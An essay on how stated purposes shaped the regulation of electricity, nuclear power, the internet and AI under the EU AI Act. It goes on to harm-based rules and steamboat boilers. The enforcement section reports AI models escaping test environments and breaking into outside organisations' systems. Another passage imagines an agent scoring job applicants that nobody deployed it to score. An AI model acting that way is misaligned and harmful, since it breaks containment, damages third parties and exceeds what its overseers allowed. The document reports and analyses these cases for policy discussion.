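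The aim of serving everybody came later. When Congress debated making the loan programme permanent in 1944, members made clear that they wanted all of rural America to have power, and the measure passed that year. From January 1950 the REA's loan contracts included a pledge to cover whole areas. More than 77% of farms had central power by June 1950, over 90% by 1953 and about 99% by 1981.

This is the REA's own account, and the agency deserves only part of the credit. Farmers earned more during and after the Second World War, and private companies also built lines, including some "spite lines" rushed into the best part of a cooperative's territory. When nearly every farm had power, the REA's borrowers supplied only slightly more than half of them. But the agency's engineers showed that the old prices were too high. A rural line had cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile before 1935, and by 1939 borrowers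 were building them for less than $825.

The government's purpose covered who should have electricity, and households decided how to use it. In one project, 84.3% of members bought an iron and a radio within a year, and 20% bought a refrigerator. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) encouraged people to use more power, partly because the cooperatives had to sell enough of it to repay their loans, and in 1938 it took a travelling show of electric equipment to 20 states. Farmers who disliked the idea could refuse to join, and some feared getting into debt to the government. They could also refuse to let the line cross their land, and cooperatives sometimes had to plead with them for months. Because farmers could refuse, opponents could tolerate the policy more easily than a rule that bound everybody.

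### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the Cold War was beginning. The Act kept private companies out of the field and created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which worked mainly on weapons. Many people already expected much more than weapons from the technology. In 1945 *Newsweek* had listed atomic cars, small power plants for the home, and tiny generators wired into clothes to keep the wearer cool in summer.

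President Dwight Eisenhower gave nuclear technology a peaceful purpose in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, which led to the Atoms for Peace programme. The following year Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own reactors and made the growth of a commercial industry a national goal. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, found that the push for commercial nuclear power had little to do with a need for electricity, since forecasts showed no urgent shortage. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in power reactors, and they wanted to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses.

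People broadly agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to build the plants. Democrats on the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted the government to do more, but their 1956 bill for six government reactors narrowly failed.

Congress had also told the AEC to protect the public from radiation, so the same commissioners had to make weapons, help the nuclear power industry grow and regulate it. The AEC's staff took safety seriously, but they were under more pressure to get reactors built than to prevent accidents. Members of Congress complained when reactors were late, while the chance of an accident was small and hard to measure, and most experts expected to solve the outstanding problems in time. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary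 regulation".

This affected a decision in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. In June, while the application was still under review, Strauss told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. The commissioners voted three to one on August 2 to grant a conditional permit. They reasoned that the company could answer the safety questions during construction, and that waiting might delay an important programme. They also refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. Ten years later, some of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of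 metal blocked the flow of coolant, although little radiation escaped.

Congress responded to the dispute over the permit in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. These rules helped outsiders see what the AEC was doing but left it responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the test did not prove that the cooling systems in power plants would fail. But the AEC had been moving money from this type of research to the fast breeder programme, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Critics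 found out anyway. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, think the AEC's staff also set strict requirements over the industry's objections, but that attention to the issues on which the AEC's performance was suspect obscured this.

Critics said that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the industry it promoted, but they did not break it up alone. During the oil crisis of 1973–74, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster. Legislators who wanted more reactors and legislators who wanted safer ones could both vote to separate promotion from regulation. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that two new agencies opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory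 Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977.

The declared purpose did not produce the industry its supporters hoped for. In 1962 the AEC predicted nuclear plants might make up as much as half of the country's generating capacity by 2000, but they made up about an eighth. High construction costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably explain most of the shortfall. The AEC might have kept more public support if it had been franker about safety, but nobody can test that.

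Congress has recently given the regulator a partly promotional purpose again. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear power or its benefits. The old statement, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, included the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Under the new one, announced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Updated Mission Statement* (2025), the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. By September 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) described this role as one of the agency's founding purposes. This is hard to reconcile with Walker and Wellock's account, in which Congress set up the NRC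 to deal with safety. The agency has not become the AEC again, because it does not make weapons and the Department of Energy still pays for reactor development. But it has been under pressure to move faster, and in March 2026 it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026). A case like the one on Lake Erie, in which safety experts say they need more evidence and the applicant has a schedule, would test how much the new wording matters.

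Economists often leave nuclear power off their lists of general-purpose technologies. Apart from ships and research, people use reactors almost entirely to generate electricity. Few companies made them, utilities bought them, and one agency, the AEC, licensed them. A national purpose ought to be much easier to pursue with a technology like that than with AI, but the AEC's purpose still interfered with its judgment about safety.

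### The internet

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, built NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect universities with supercomputer centres. The network became the backbone of the American internet, the main long-distance link between smaller networks. Because taxpayers paid for it, the NSF restricted its use. *Commercialization of the Internet*, the report of a 1990 Harvard workshop, and *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a later posting to a mailing list on internet history, both give the purpose from 1988 as "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 the NSF changed this to supporting research and education, which was loose enough for a company to argue that selling a service to researchers qualified.

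The February 1992 version of the NSFNET acceptable use policy allowed announcements of new products for use in research or teaching, "but not advertising of any kind". It also ruled out most for-profit activity and extensive private business. Andrew Partan of the internet provider UUNET circulated this version in an email, *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks* (1992). The policy covered only the backbone, and the NSF expected connected networks to write their own rules. Enforcement may also have been weak. In *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, Bärwolff (2009) asked internet historians whether the NSF had ever cut anyone off or even told anyone off, and noted that the project's final report did not address this.

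Commercial use outgrew the policy for practical reasons. Regional networks wanted paying business customers to help cover their costs. In 1991 UUNET and other commercial providers connected their networks directly to each other, so companies could exchange messages without using the backbone. But a regional network linked to both the backbone and the commercial networks had to work out which traffic counted as research, and its equipment could not distinguish research emails from commercial ones. The nonprofit that ran the backbone for the NSF then set up a company to sell commercial access over the same lines, and rivals complained that it was profiting from a public asset.

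In October 1992 Congress changed the law to let the NSF support networks that people used substantially for other things, as long as the extra uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. Research and education remained the official purpose, and Congress let in commerce as a means to it, on the reasoning that more users would pay for more capacity. The NSF closed its backbone service on April 30, 1995, and commercial carriers took over, with NSF subsidies to help the regional networks through the change. After that, no public body was responsible for saying what the general network was for, and Congress had never voted to make it a place for shopping or advertising.

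At the same time, the White House was changing its mind about whether government should lead. In December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore said that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them over to industry. Less than five years later, the Clinton administration credited the internet's growth to private leadership. Simon (1998) compares the two statements in *Present at the Creation* and calls the change "an extraordinary turnabout".

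The later statement comes from *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997. It told governments to let the private sector lead, avoid new taxes on internet commerce and encourage companies to regulate themselves. President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles in a directive reprinted in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The administration wanted government action against fraud and warned that it would reconsider its approach if companies failed to protect privacy. But it thought regulation was justified only where needed to reach "an important goal on which there is a broad consensus".

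Only regulators had to show that people agreed on the goal. A company could start tracking its visitors without any consensus. Where people disagreed, as they did about how much privacy to give up for a free service, companies decided. Congress passed a privacy law for children under 13 in 1998, after the White House had warned that children might need government protection. Most legislators already agreed on the goal of protecting children. Congress passed no general privacy law for adults in the next 25 years.

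### How advertising became the default purpose

In October 1994, less than three years after the NSF wrote its ban on advertising, the online magazine *HotWired* began running banner advertisements. Advertisers were ready to pay, and publishers had few other ways to earn money. Readers were used to getting things online for free, and there was no convenient way to charge someone a few cents for a page. Even in 1997 the White House described electronic money as still under development.

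Engineers at Netscape, which made an early web browser, introduced the cookie in 1994 so that a site could remember a visitor, for example to keep track of a shopping basket. Advertising companies soon found that they could use cookies to recognise the same browser on many sites and show people advertisements based on what they had looked at before. Under the 1997 approach, the companies could collect this information with few legal limits. The more they collected, the more they could charge advertisers, and the harder it became for a rival to persuade people to pay for a similar service. Social networks later had a reason to keep people looking at the screen for longer, because they could then show them more advertisements.

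Each of these decisions was sensible for whoever made it. By the time many legislators objected to the result, billions of people relied on services that advertising paid for, and banning the advertising would have meant charging them or closing the services. Retailers sell goods online and Wikipedia runs on donations, but advertising became the default purpose of search engines and social networks, in the sense that people who worked on them had to justify any change that reduced advertising revenue.

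France's Minitel network is a rough comparison. From 1984 the telephone authority that ran it charged callers by the minute on their phone bills and passed part of the money to the services' owners. These fees supported thousands of services. Many were erotic chat lines, so a different way of paying did not lead to especially worthy uses, but the owners did not depend on advertisers. The state controlled Minitel far more tightly than anyone controlled the internet, so billing can't be the whole explanation. Still, the comparison suggests that the American default came partly from how people could pay, not only from what they wanted.

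The Californian tomato harvester had a similar history. Growers with large farms could pay for the machine, so the industry came to suit them. To predict what purpose a technology will serve by default, it probably helps to ask who will pay its running costs and who will find it hard to stop using it later. A company that offers a free chatbot also has to decide who will pay to run it.

### How much three cases can support

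Governments can regulate a technology before agreeing on what it is for. State commissions controlled electricity prices for nearly thirty years before the Rural Electrification Administration existed. Stating a purpose does not keep a technology to that purpose either. The internet began as a research network and is now used for much else. But the delay in deciding whom electricity should serve did harm rural families, many of whom carried water and worked by lamplight for decades after engineers knew how to connect them. Price and safety rules were useful, but they could not replace that decision.

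Three cases can't show how often a stated purpose helps. All three come from one rich country, and people remember them because the technologies mattered. Adding steam boilers, motor cars and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms) would make the sample larger, but it still wouldn't be random. Each outcome also has several possible causes. Farmers might have got electricity by 1960 without the REA, and nuclear plants would have been expensive whatever Congress had said about them.

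The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) had a purpose that worked much better than that of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). One likely reason is that the REA did not also have to decide whether electricity was safe. Anyone could check its progress by counting connected farms, and people who did not want the service could usually decline it. The AEC's success depended on reactors that it also had to judge. Progress toward China's AI adoption targets is as easy to count as connected farms, but an official who has to meet those targets and also decide whether a hospital's AI system is safe has the same conflict as the AEC. American officials told to pursue AI dominance would have it too if they also had to approve new models.

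### Does AI move too fast, or concentrate too much power?

Someone could accept all of this and reply that AI leaves less time. Electricity spread over half a century, whereas about half of American adults were using chatbots little more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Advertising became established on the web within a few years. If AI's default purposes form as quickly, everyone will already depend on them by the time a decision as late as the REA is made. Deciding late may also do more damage with AI. A cooperative could connect a farm in 1950 almost as easily as in 1930, but a company that has replaced its staff with software may no longer be able to find people who know how to do the work.

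This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not show that governments should settle the purpose first. Nuclear power had an official goal, and it also grew quickly for a while. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%. Companies were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when their operating experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less. The regulators could not keep up, and they worked for an agency that was supposed to promote nuclear power. When a technology changes quickly, officials have less time to discover that they chose the wrong purpose, and companies have invested more in that purpose by the time officials find out.

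The worry about concentrated power is also serious, but not new. In the early 1930s eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the private electricity business. In August 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest of them, but did not decide what people should use electricity for. Meanwhile, the Rural Electrification Administration lent money to cooperatives that gave farmers an alternative to the private companies. Online, power was spread among many small firms in 1995 but later became concentrated, so a competitive start does not prevent this.

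A government committed to a technology can also be in a weak position when only a few companies can deliver it. Private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for at most $60 million, too little to pay for a serious accident. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government provided more insurance. Congress had already made a nuclear industry a national goal, and that August it agreed to cover up to $500 million in damage per accident.

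## Rules that depend on the stated purpose of a product

Regulators of ordinary products usually let companies make what they like, but each company has to state what its product is for, and the rules it must follow depend on that statement. These regulators decide far less than Congress did when it backed nuclear power and gave a whole industry its purpose. Under European medical device law, for example, a company can sell a step-counting wristband with little formality. If it advertises the same wristband for detecting an irregular heartbeat, the wristband counts as a medical device and the company needs clinical evidence.

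The European Union (EU) applied this method to AI in the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which entered into force that August. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of AI that people can trust. So legislators agreed that Europeans should use more AI, within limits that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. They did not agree on what Europeans should use it for, and left sellers and buyers to decide that for each product.

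### From a sales brochure to a risk class

The EU's AI Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Inspectors look for it in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation, so a salesman's promise can matter as much as the manual. The article also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. This gives inspectors something to test in a general-purpose technology. A chatbot has no single function to test, as a smoke alarm does, but if the provider says it handles refunds, an inspector can check whether it does.

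The purpose also decides the risk class. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. The next class down is high-risk, and *Article 6* gives two ways for a system to fall into it. The system may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift, or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Providers of most other systems only have to be open with users, or have no duties at all.

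To write Annex III, legislators had to agree that bad software can seriously harm job applicants, but not whether good hiring software should find the fastest workers or give overlooked people a chance. Annex III also includes software that helps judges interpret facts and law. The provider of such software must allow for human oversight, which would satisfy some, but not all, of the people who share Tasioulas's objection to robot judges.

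A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities on request.

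### A customer-service chatbot that reads CVs

Suppose a software company sells a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions about deliveries and refunds, and describes it that way everywhere. Customer service isn't in Annex III. The company's main duty, in force since August 2, 2026, is to make sure shoppers know they are dealing with a machine. A retailer buys the chatbot. Its personnel department receives 900 applications for 40 temporary jobs, and somebody pastes the CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranked shortlist.

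Annex III covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The retailer is now using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose that its maker never declared.

The software company might have foreseen this. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of such misuse as well as of proper use. But the chatbot was not high-risk when the company sold it, and a customer's misuse does not reclassify the company's product.

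Instead, according to the European Commission's copy of *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The retailer now has to write technical documentation, manage risks and show compliance for a chatbot it did not build. The software company stops being the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

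A careful software company will write that sentence into its terms. The retailer then has duties that it cannot fulfil without information it has no right to, so it would be sensible to stop, or to buy software made for recruitment. That may be what the legislators wanted, but it will only happen if the retailer's managers know what their staff are doing. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer named Scannell calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become a provider without realising it. The applicant ranked 41st would probably not find out either. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027, so the retailer is not yet in danger under these provisions, but data protection and discrimination law already apply.

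The boundary is also hard to see in day-to-day office work. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists examples of recruitment tools on each side of it. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. Tools that copy details from CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt. Software that helps an applicant improve her own CV is outside the category altogether, because she controls it rather than the employer. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the test is whether the output "materially influences" a decision about someone. A two-line summary of a CV could do that by leaving out the three years an applicant spent running a shop. The same chatbot can therefore be exempt or high-risk, depending on what an employee types.

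CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a similar example, in which personnel staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series and gain from a high threshold, but the warning seems right. If one employee's request for a summary made a retailer a provider, hardly any retailer could carry out the conformity assessment.

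### Products sold for everything

Unlike the customer-service chatbot, which had a specific purpose that the retailer could change, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT have no specific purpose in that sense, and their makers sell them partly on that basis. Journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported that some providers of such systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to the Act.

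The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation in May 2026. Under these guidelines, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows that use, such as a manager sorting CVs. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the AI Act means.

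This is a reasonable answer to companies that advertise one thing and disclaim it in small print. But it treats a provider that states no purpose as intending every purpose, so the provider of a general assistant would have to meet the standards for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking before anybody had used it for any of them. It might also shift the burden from the customer back to the provider. The rule in Article 25 about changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. A customer can become the provider of a system that is already high-risk only by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it, and pasting in CVs does neither if the original provider is already treated as intending that use. On a literal reading, the retailer that screened CVs with a general assistant would remain a deployer, while the retailer that did the same with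 the customer-service chatbot would become a provider. DLA Piper nevertheless reads the guidelines as leaving most of the burden on whoever directs the high-risk use, so the question will probably stay disputed for some time.

A company could avoid the problem by building the limit into the product, so that the assistant refuses to rank job applicants. The company would lose customers, but its declared purpose would be true.

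CERRE describes a further difficulty with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision: an agent may take steps towards a high-risk purpose that no one deployed it for. For example, a shop manager might tell an agent to fill vacancies on the tills, and the agent might decide to score the applicants, even though the provider never declared that purpose and the manager never chose it. CERRE concludes that Article 25 suits deliberate choices about deployment much better than cases like this.

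Legislators have not settled on one response. Their July 2026 amendments to the Act tied the definition of a safety component more closely to the purpose the provider determines (recital 7 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). But the amendments banned "nudification" apps, and the ban covers some systems whose providers never intended them to produce such images.

### Models without a particular purpose

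The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, relied on intended purpose and a list of high-risk uses. It had no rules for models without a particular purpose. A company that offered such a model for others to build on could argue that it had declared no high-risk use, and leave the duties to its customers.

The member states first tried to extend the original method. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, their ministers adopted a position that would have applied a modified version of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. Providers who excluded those uses in good faith would have been exempt. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted instead to impose duties on the developers of "foundation models" regardless of how people used them. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on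 models and proposed codes of conduct. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 included a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

During the negotiations, European companies heard repeatedly that the chapter would apply only to developers such as OpenAI, Mistral and Google's DeepMind. According to LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple*, officials then added a provision in the last technical meetings that extended duties to companies that alter someone else's model.

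The chapter applies to models, which are trained components, while the high-risk rules apply to systems, which are the products built around them. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The 2021 proposal left these models out because they had no particular purpose, which is now close to being the reason for including them.

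Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on one model. They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and loss of human control.

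Legislators could not use purpose to decide which models belonged in this upper group, and experts had no agreed test of capability, so legislators chose the amount of computation. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days, and in practice rather longer, because chips seldom run at full speed.

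The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its capability, because developers who train larger models on more data have generally got more capable ones. A developer knows this amount before it releases the model, often before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. Unlike a usage policy, the amount does not depend on how the company describes its product. The company can still try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

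But the 10^25 threshold measures the computation used to train a model, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. It is also a poor guide to many ordinary harms. A model trained with a tenth of that amount could rank job applicants unfairly at thousands of companies.

Computation also stands in for purpose when a customer modifies a model. The Act does not specify when the customer becomes responsible for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the usual benchmark is whether the modification used one-third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the retailer spends a few hundred euros adjusting a model to score applicants. This completely changes the model's use but falls far below the benchmark, so only the rules for systems would cover the change.

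### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter through its AI Office. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can also be fined just for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

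The Commission began by asking companies about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. By late August it had questioned more than 30 in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It had particular reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

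On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone under the chapter by then.

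A case would depend partly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act point out that both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

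The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an argument based on that exclusion looks weak. Although the agents reached the real world, Article 3 defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to break into Hugging Face. The Commission may have a better argument about timing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, even inside the company. If staff were already using one of these models for ordinary work, or the company had already released it, the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

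Exempting research makes sense for a product that can hurt outsiders only once somebody uses it, but an AI agent can damage other people's computers during testing, before it has any customers.

The Commission's choice of first cases worries some civil society groups. In August Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also look at fundamental rights. Her worry is more pressing because officials can already enforce the rules that apply regardless of purpose, which deal mostly with catastrophes, but not yet the high-risk rules that would protect a job applicant.

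### Approval by the people affected

Under the Act, providers state a purpose and officials check it, but applicants, patients and pupils have no vote on whether the purpose is good. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose giving them one. Their ideal is that "individuals should only be impacted by AI systems they explicitly approve".

Before a system affects anyone, its operator would publish a statement of the system's purpose, its data and energy use, the values its developers trained into it, the people it is likely to affect and the risks to them. Those people would then approve or refuse the system, and would be paid for the effort of understanding it. Approval would last for a fixed time. Anyone affected without having approved, or in a way they did not approve, could file a complaint, and the penalty might be a fine or a halt to the system. In one example, a teacher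 wants to use a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. She asks the parents and the school's administrators for approval for one school year. If the model's supplier has misled her, she stops using the model and complains to the supplier.

Hodel and Kotut's approach handles a change of purpose better than Article 25 does. A retailer that moved its chatbot from refunds to recruitment would need new approval from new people, whether or not recruitment was on an official list. Their approach also lets each operator in the chain take responsibility for its own use.

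Hodel and Kotut concede that the ideal is "practically infeasible". Their proposal has the same problem with general-purpose products. Parents can judge a plan to grade essays with AI for a year, but nobody could list everyone ChatGPT affects or describe to them what they would be approving. Hodel and Kotut accept that approval takes far more effort for such a system than for one a small company uses internally.

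Deep disagreement would remain even in the classroom. Hodel and Kotut suggest an approval score, the share of affected people who approve. If 24 of 30 families agree, the score is 0.8, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough. Going ahead would leave six families with a system they rejected, which the ideal forbids, while holding back would let those six overrule the other 24. Hodel and Kotut suggest that the school could add a second model with different values, which might help parents who dislike the first model's politics but not those who want a person to read their child's essays. Those parents could not rely on the complaint procedure either, since Hodel and Kotut think mere political disagreement may not be grounds for a complaint.

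Nearly all 900 job applicants would approve the retailer's software if refusing meant losing the chance of a job, so a score close to 1 would give the retailer very little information. A representative could bargain harder for them. In Germany an employer already needs the works council's consent for its hiring guidelines, including any it drew up with AI, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides cannot agree. But existing staff elect the council, and it answers to them, so applicants rejected by the software get no vote.

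## Rules against harm

Job applicants may never agree on what hiring software should achieve, but hardly any of them want it to reject people because of their race. Legislators can write a rule based on that agreement alone. Harm-based regulation specifies the harms that people must prevent and allows all other uses, so it does not depend on a national purpose or on a provider's description of its own product.

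### Evils people can agree on

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". This rule, known as the harm principle, limits governments without obliging them to forbid every harm. For example, Mill thought the law should usually ignore the loss of someone beaten by a better candidate in a competitive examination.

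Mill's own reasons were not neutral. He valued free choice partly because he thought people develop their characters by choosing, and someone who cares more about salvation than about character could reject that. The political theorist Judith Shklar tried to assume less. Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* that she began from a greatest evil rather than a highest good. That evil was cruelty and the fear that comes with it, which she thought everyone recognises and would escape if they could. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, this approach is especially useful where conflicts over values won't go away, because people can agree on what is bad without agreeing on what is good.

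Watching for evils may also reveal problems sooner. According to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, Shklar would have preferred indexes of cruelty to those of economic freedom or happiness, since a country can prosper while its officials brutalise people.

In *Putting Cruelty First*, an essay on *Dissent* magazine's website, Shklar wrote that most people might agree about right and wrong and still "differ enormously" in how they rank the vices. For a believer who understands sin as an offence against God, pride is worse than cruelty. Legislators can often list evils without ranking them, but they need a ranking when preventing one evil means giving up something else. A law that makes websites check ages, for instance, protects children by collecting adults' identity documents.

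### From an injury to an enforceable rule

Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend insulin doses, and some patients receive too much and fall unconscious. Everyone thinks this is bad, but inspectors need a specific rule to enforce. Legislators have to name the injury precisely enough for a doctor to record it, so a rule against "loss of consciousness after an overdose" is better than one against "unsafe care".

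Rules against harm also need a baseline, a situation to compare the patient's with. If doctors gave dangerous doses to 10 patients in 1,000 and the software does so to 6, the software harms 6 patients compared with perfect dosing but harms 4 fewer than the doctors did. Some of those 6 would have received a safe dose from a doctor, so the software leaves them worse off even though it harms fewer patients overall.

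Then someone has to show that the software caused the injury, rather than, say, the patient skipping a meal or a nurse ignoring a warning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares two ways of writing this test. California's test is whether an AI model could contribute to the harm, while New York's RAISE bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which is harder to show.

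Legislators must still choose a threshold, such as one unconscious patient or a certain error rate, decide whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor has the duty to prevent the injury, and set the penalty. People who agree completely about the injury can disagree about any of these choices.

### Steamboat boilers

Americans took decades to work through these choices for steamboats. High-pressure engines suited the fast, shallow rivers of the West, but their boilers burst, and passengers were scalded, crushed or drowned. The Patent Office estimated that 233 explosions killed about 2,560 people between 1816 and 1848. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, the 1966 article that is the starting point for most later work, the historian John G. Burke argued that the explosions changed Americans' attitude to government regulation. Planters, migrants and gamblers travelled on the boats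 for different reasons, but they all had an interest in preventing explosions.

But they did not know why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that when the water ran low, the remaining steam became very hot, and any water that then reached it flashed into enough new steam to burst the boiler. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee to investigate, and the US Treasury paid for its apparatus. The committee built a small boiler with glass windows and injected water into very hot steam. The pressure fell, and fell further when they injected more.

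The committee then raised the pressure slowly in iron and copper vessels until they exploded violently. Many engineers had believed that a boiler would only tear if the pressure built up gradually. The committee also found that gauge cocks, the taps engineers opened to check the water level, gave false readings because boiling water foams, and that a glass tube worked better. A further report in 1837 covered the strength of boiler metals, including how much iron weakens at high temperatures.

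The committee drafted a bill, but Congress passed a much weaker law in July 1838. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid $5 for each inspection. Captains and engineers could go to prison for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, and when a boiler burst, courts would presume negligence unless the owner showed otherwise. The law required judges to appoint skilled and competent inspectors, but it did not define competence, specify a test for inspectors to carry out, or set a pressure limit for them to enforce. Brockman's book about the politics and rhetoric of the 1838 law includes a chapter titled "The Law Didn't Work".

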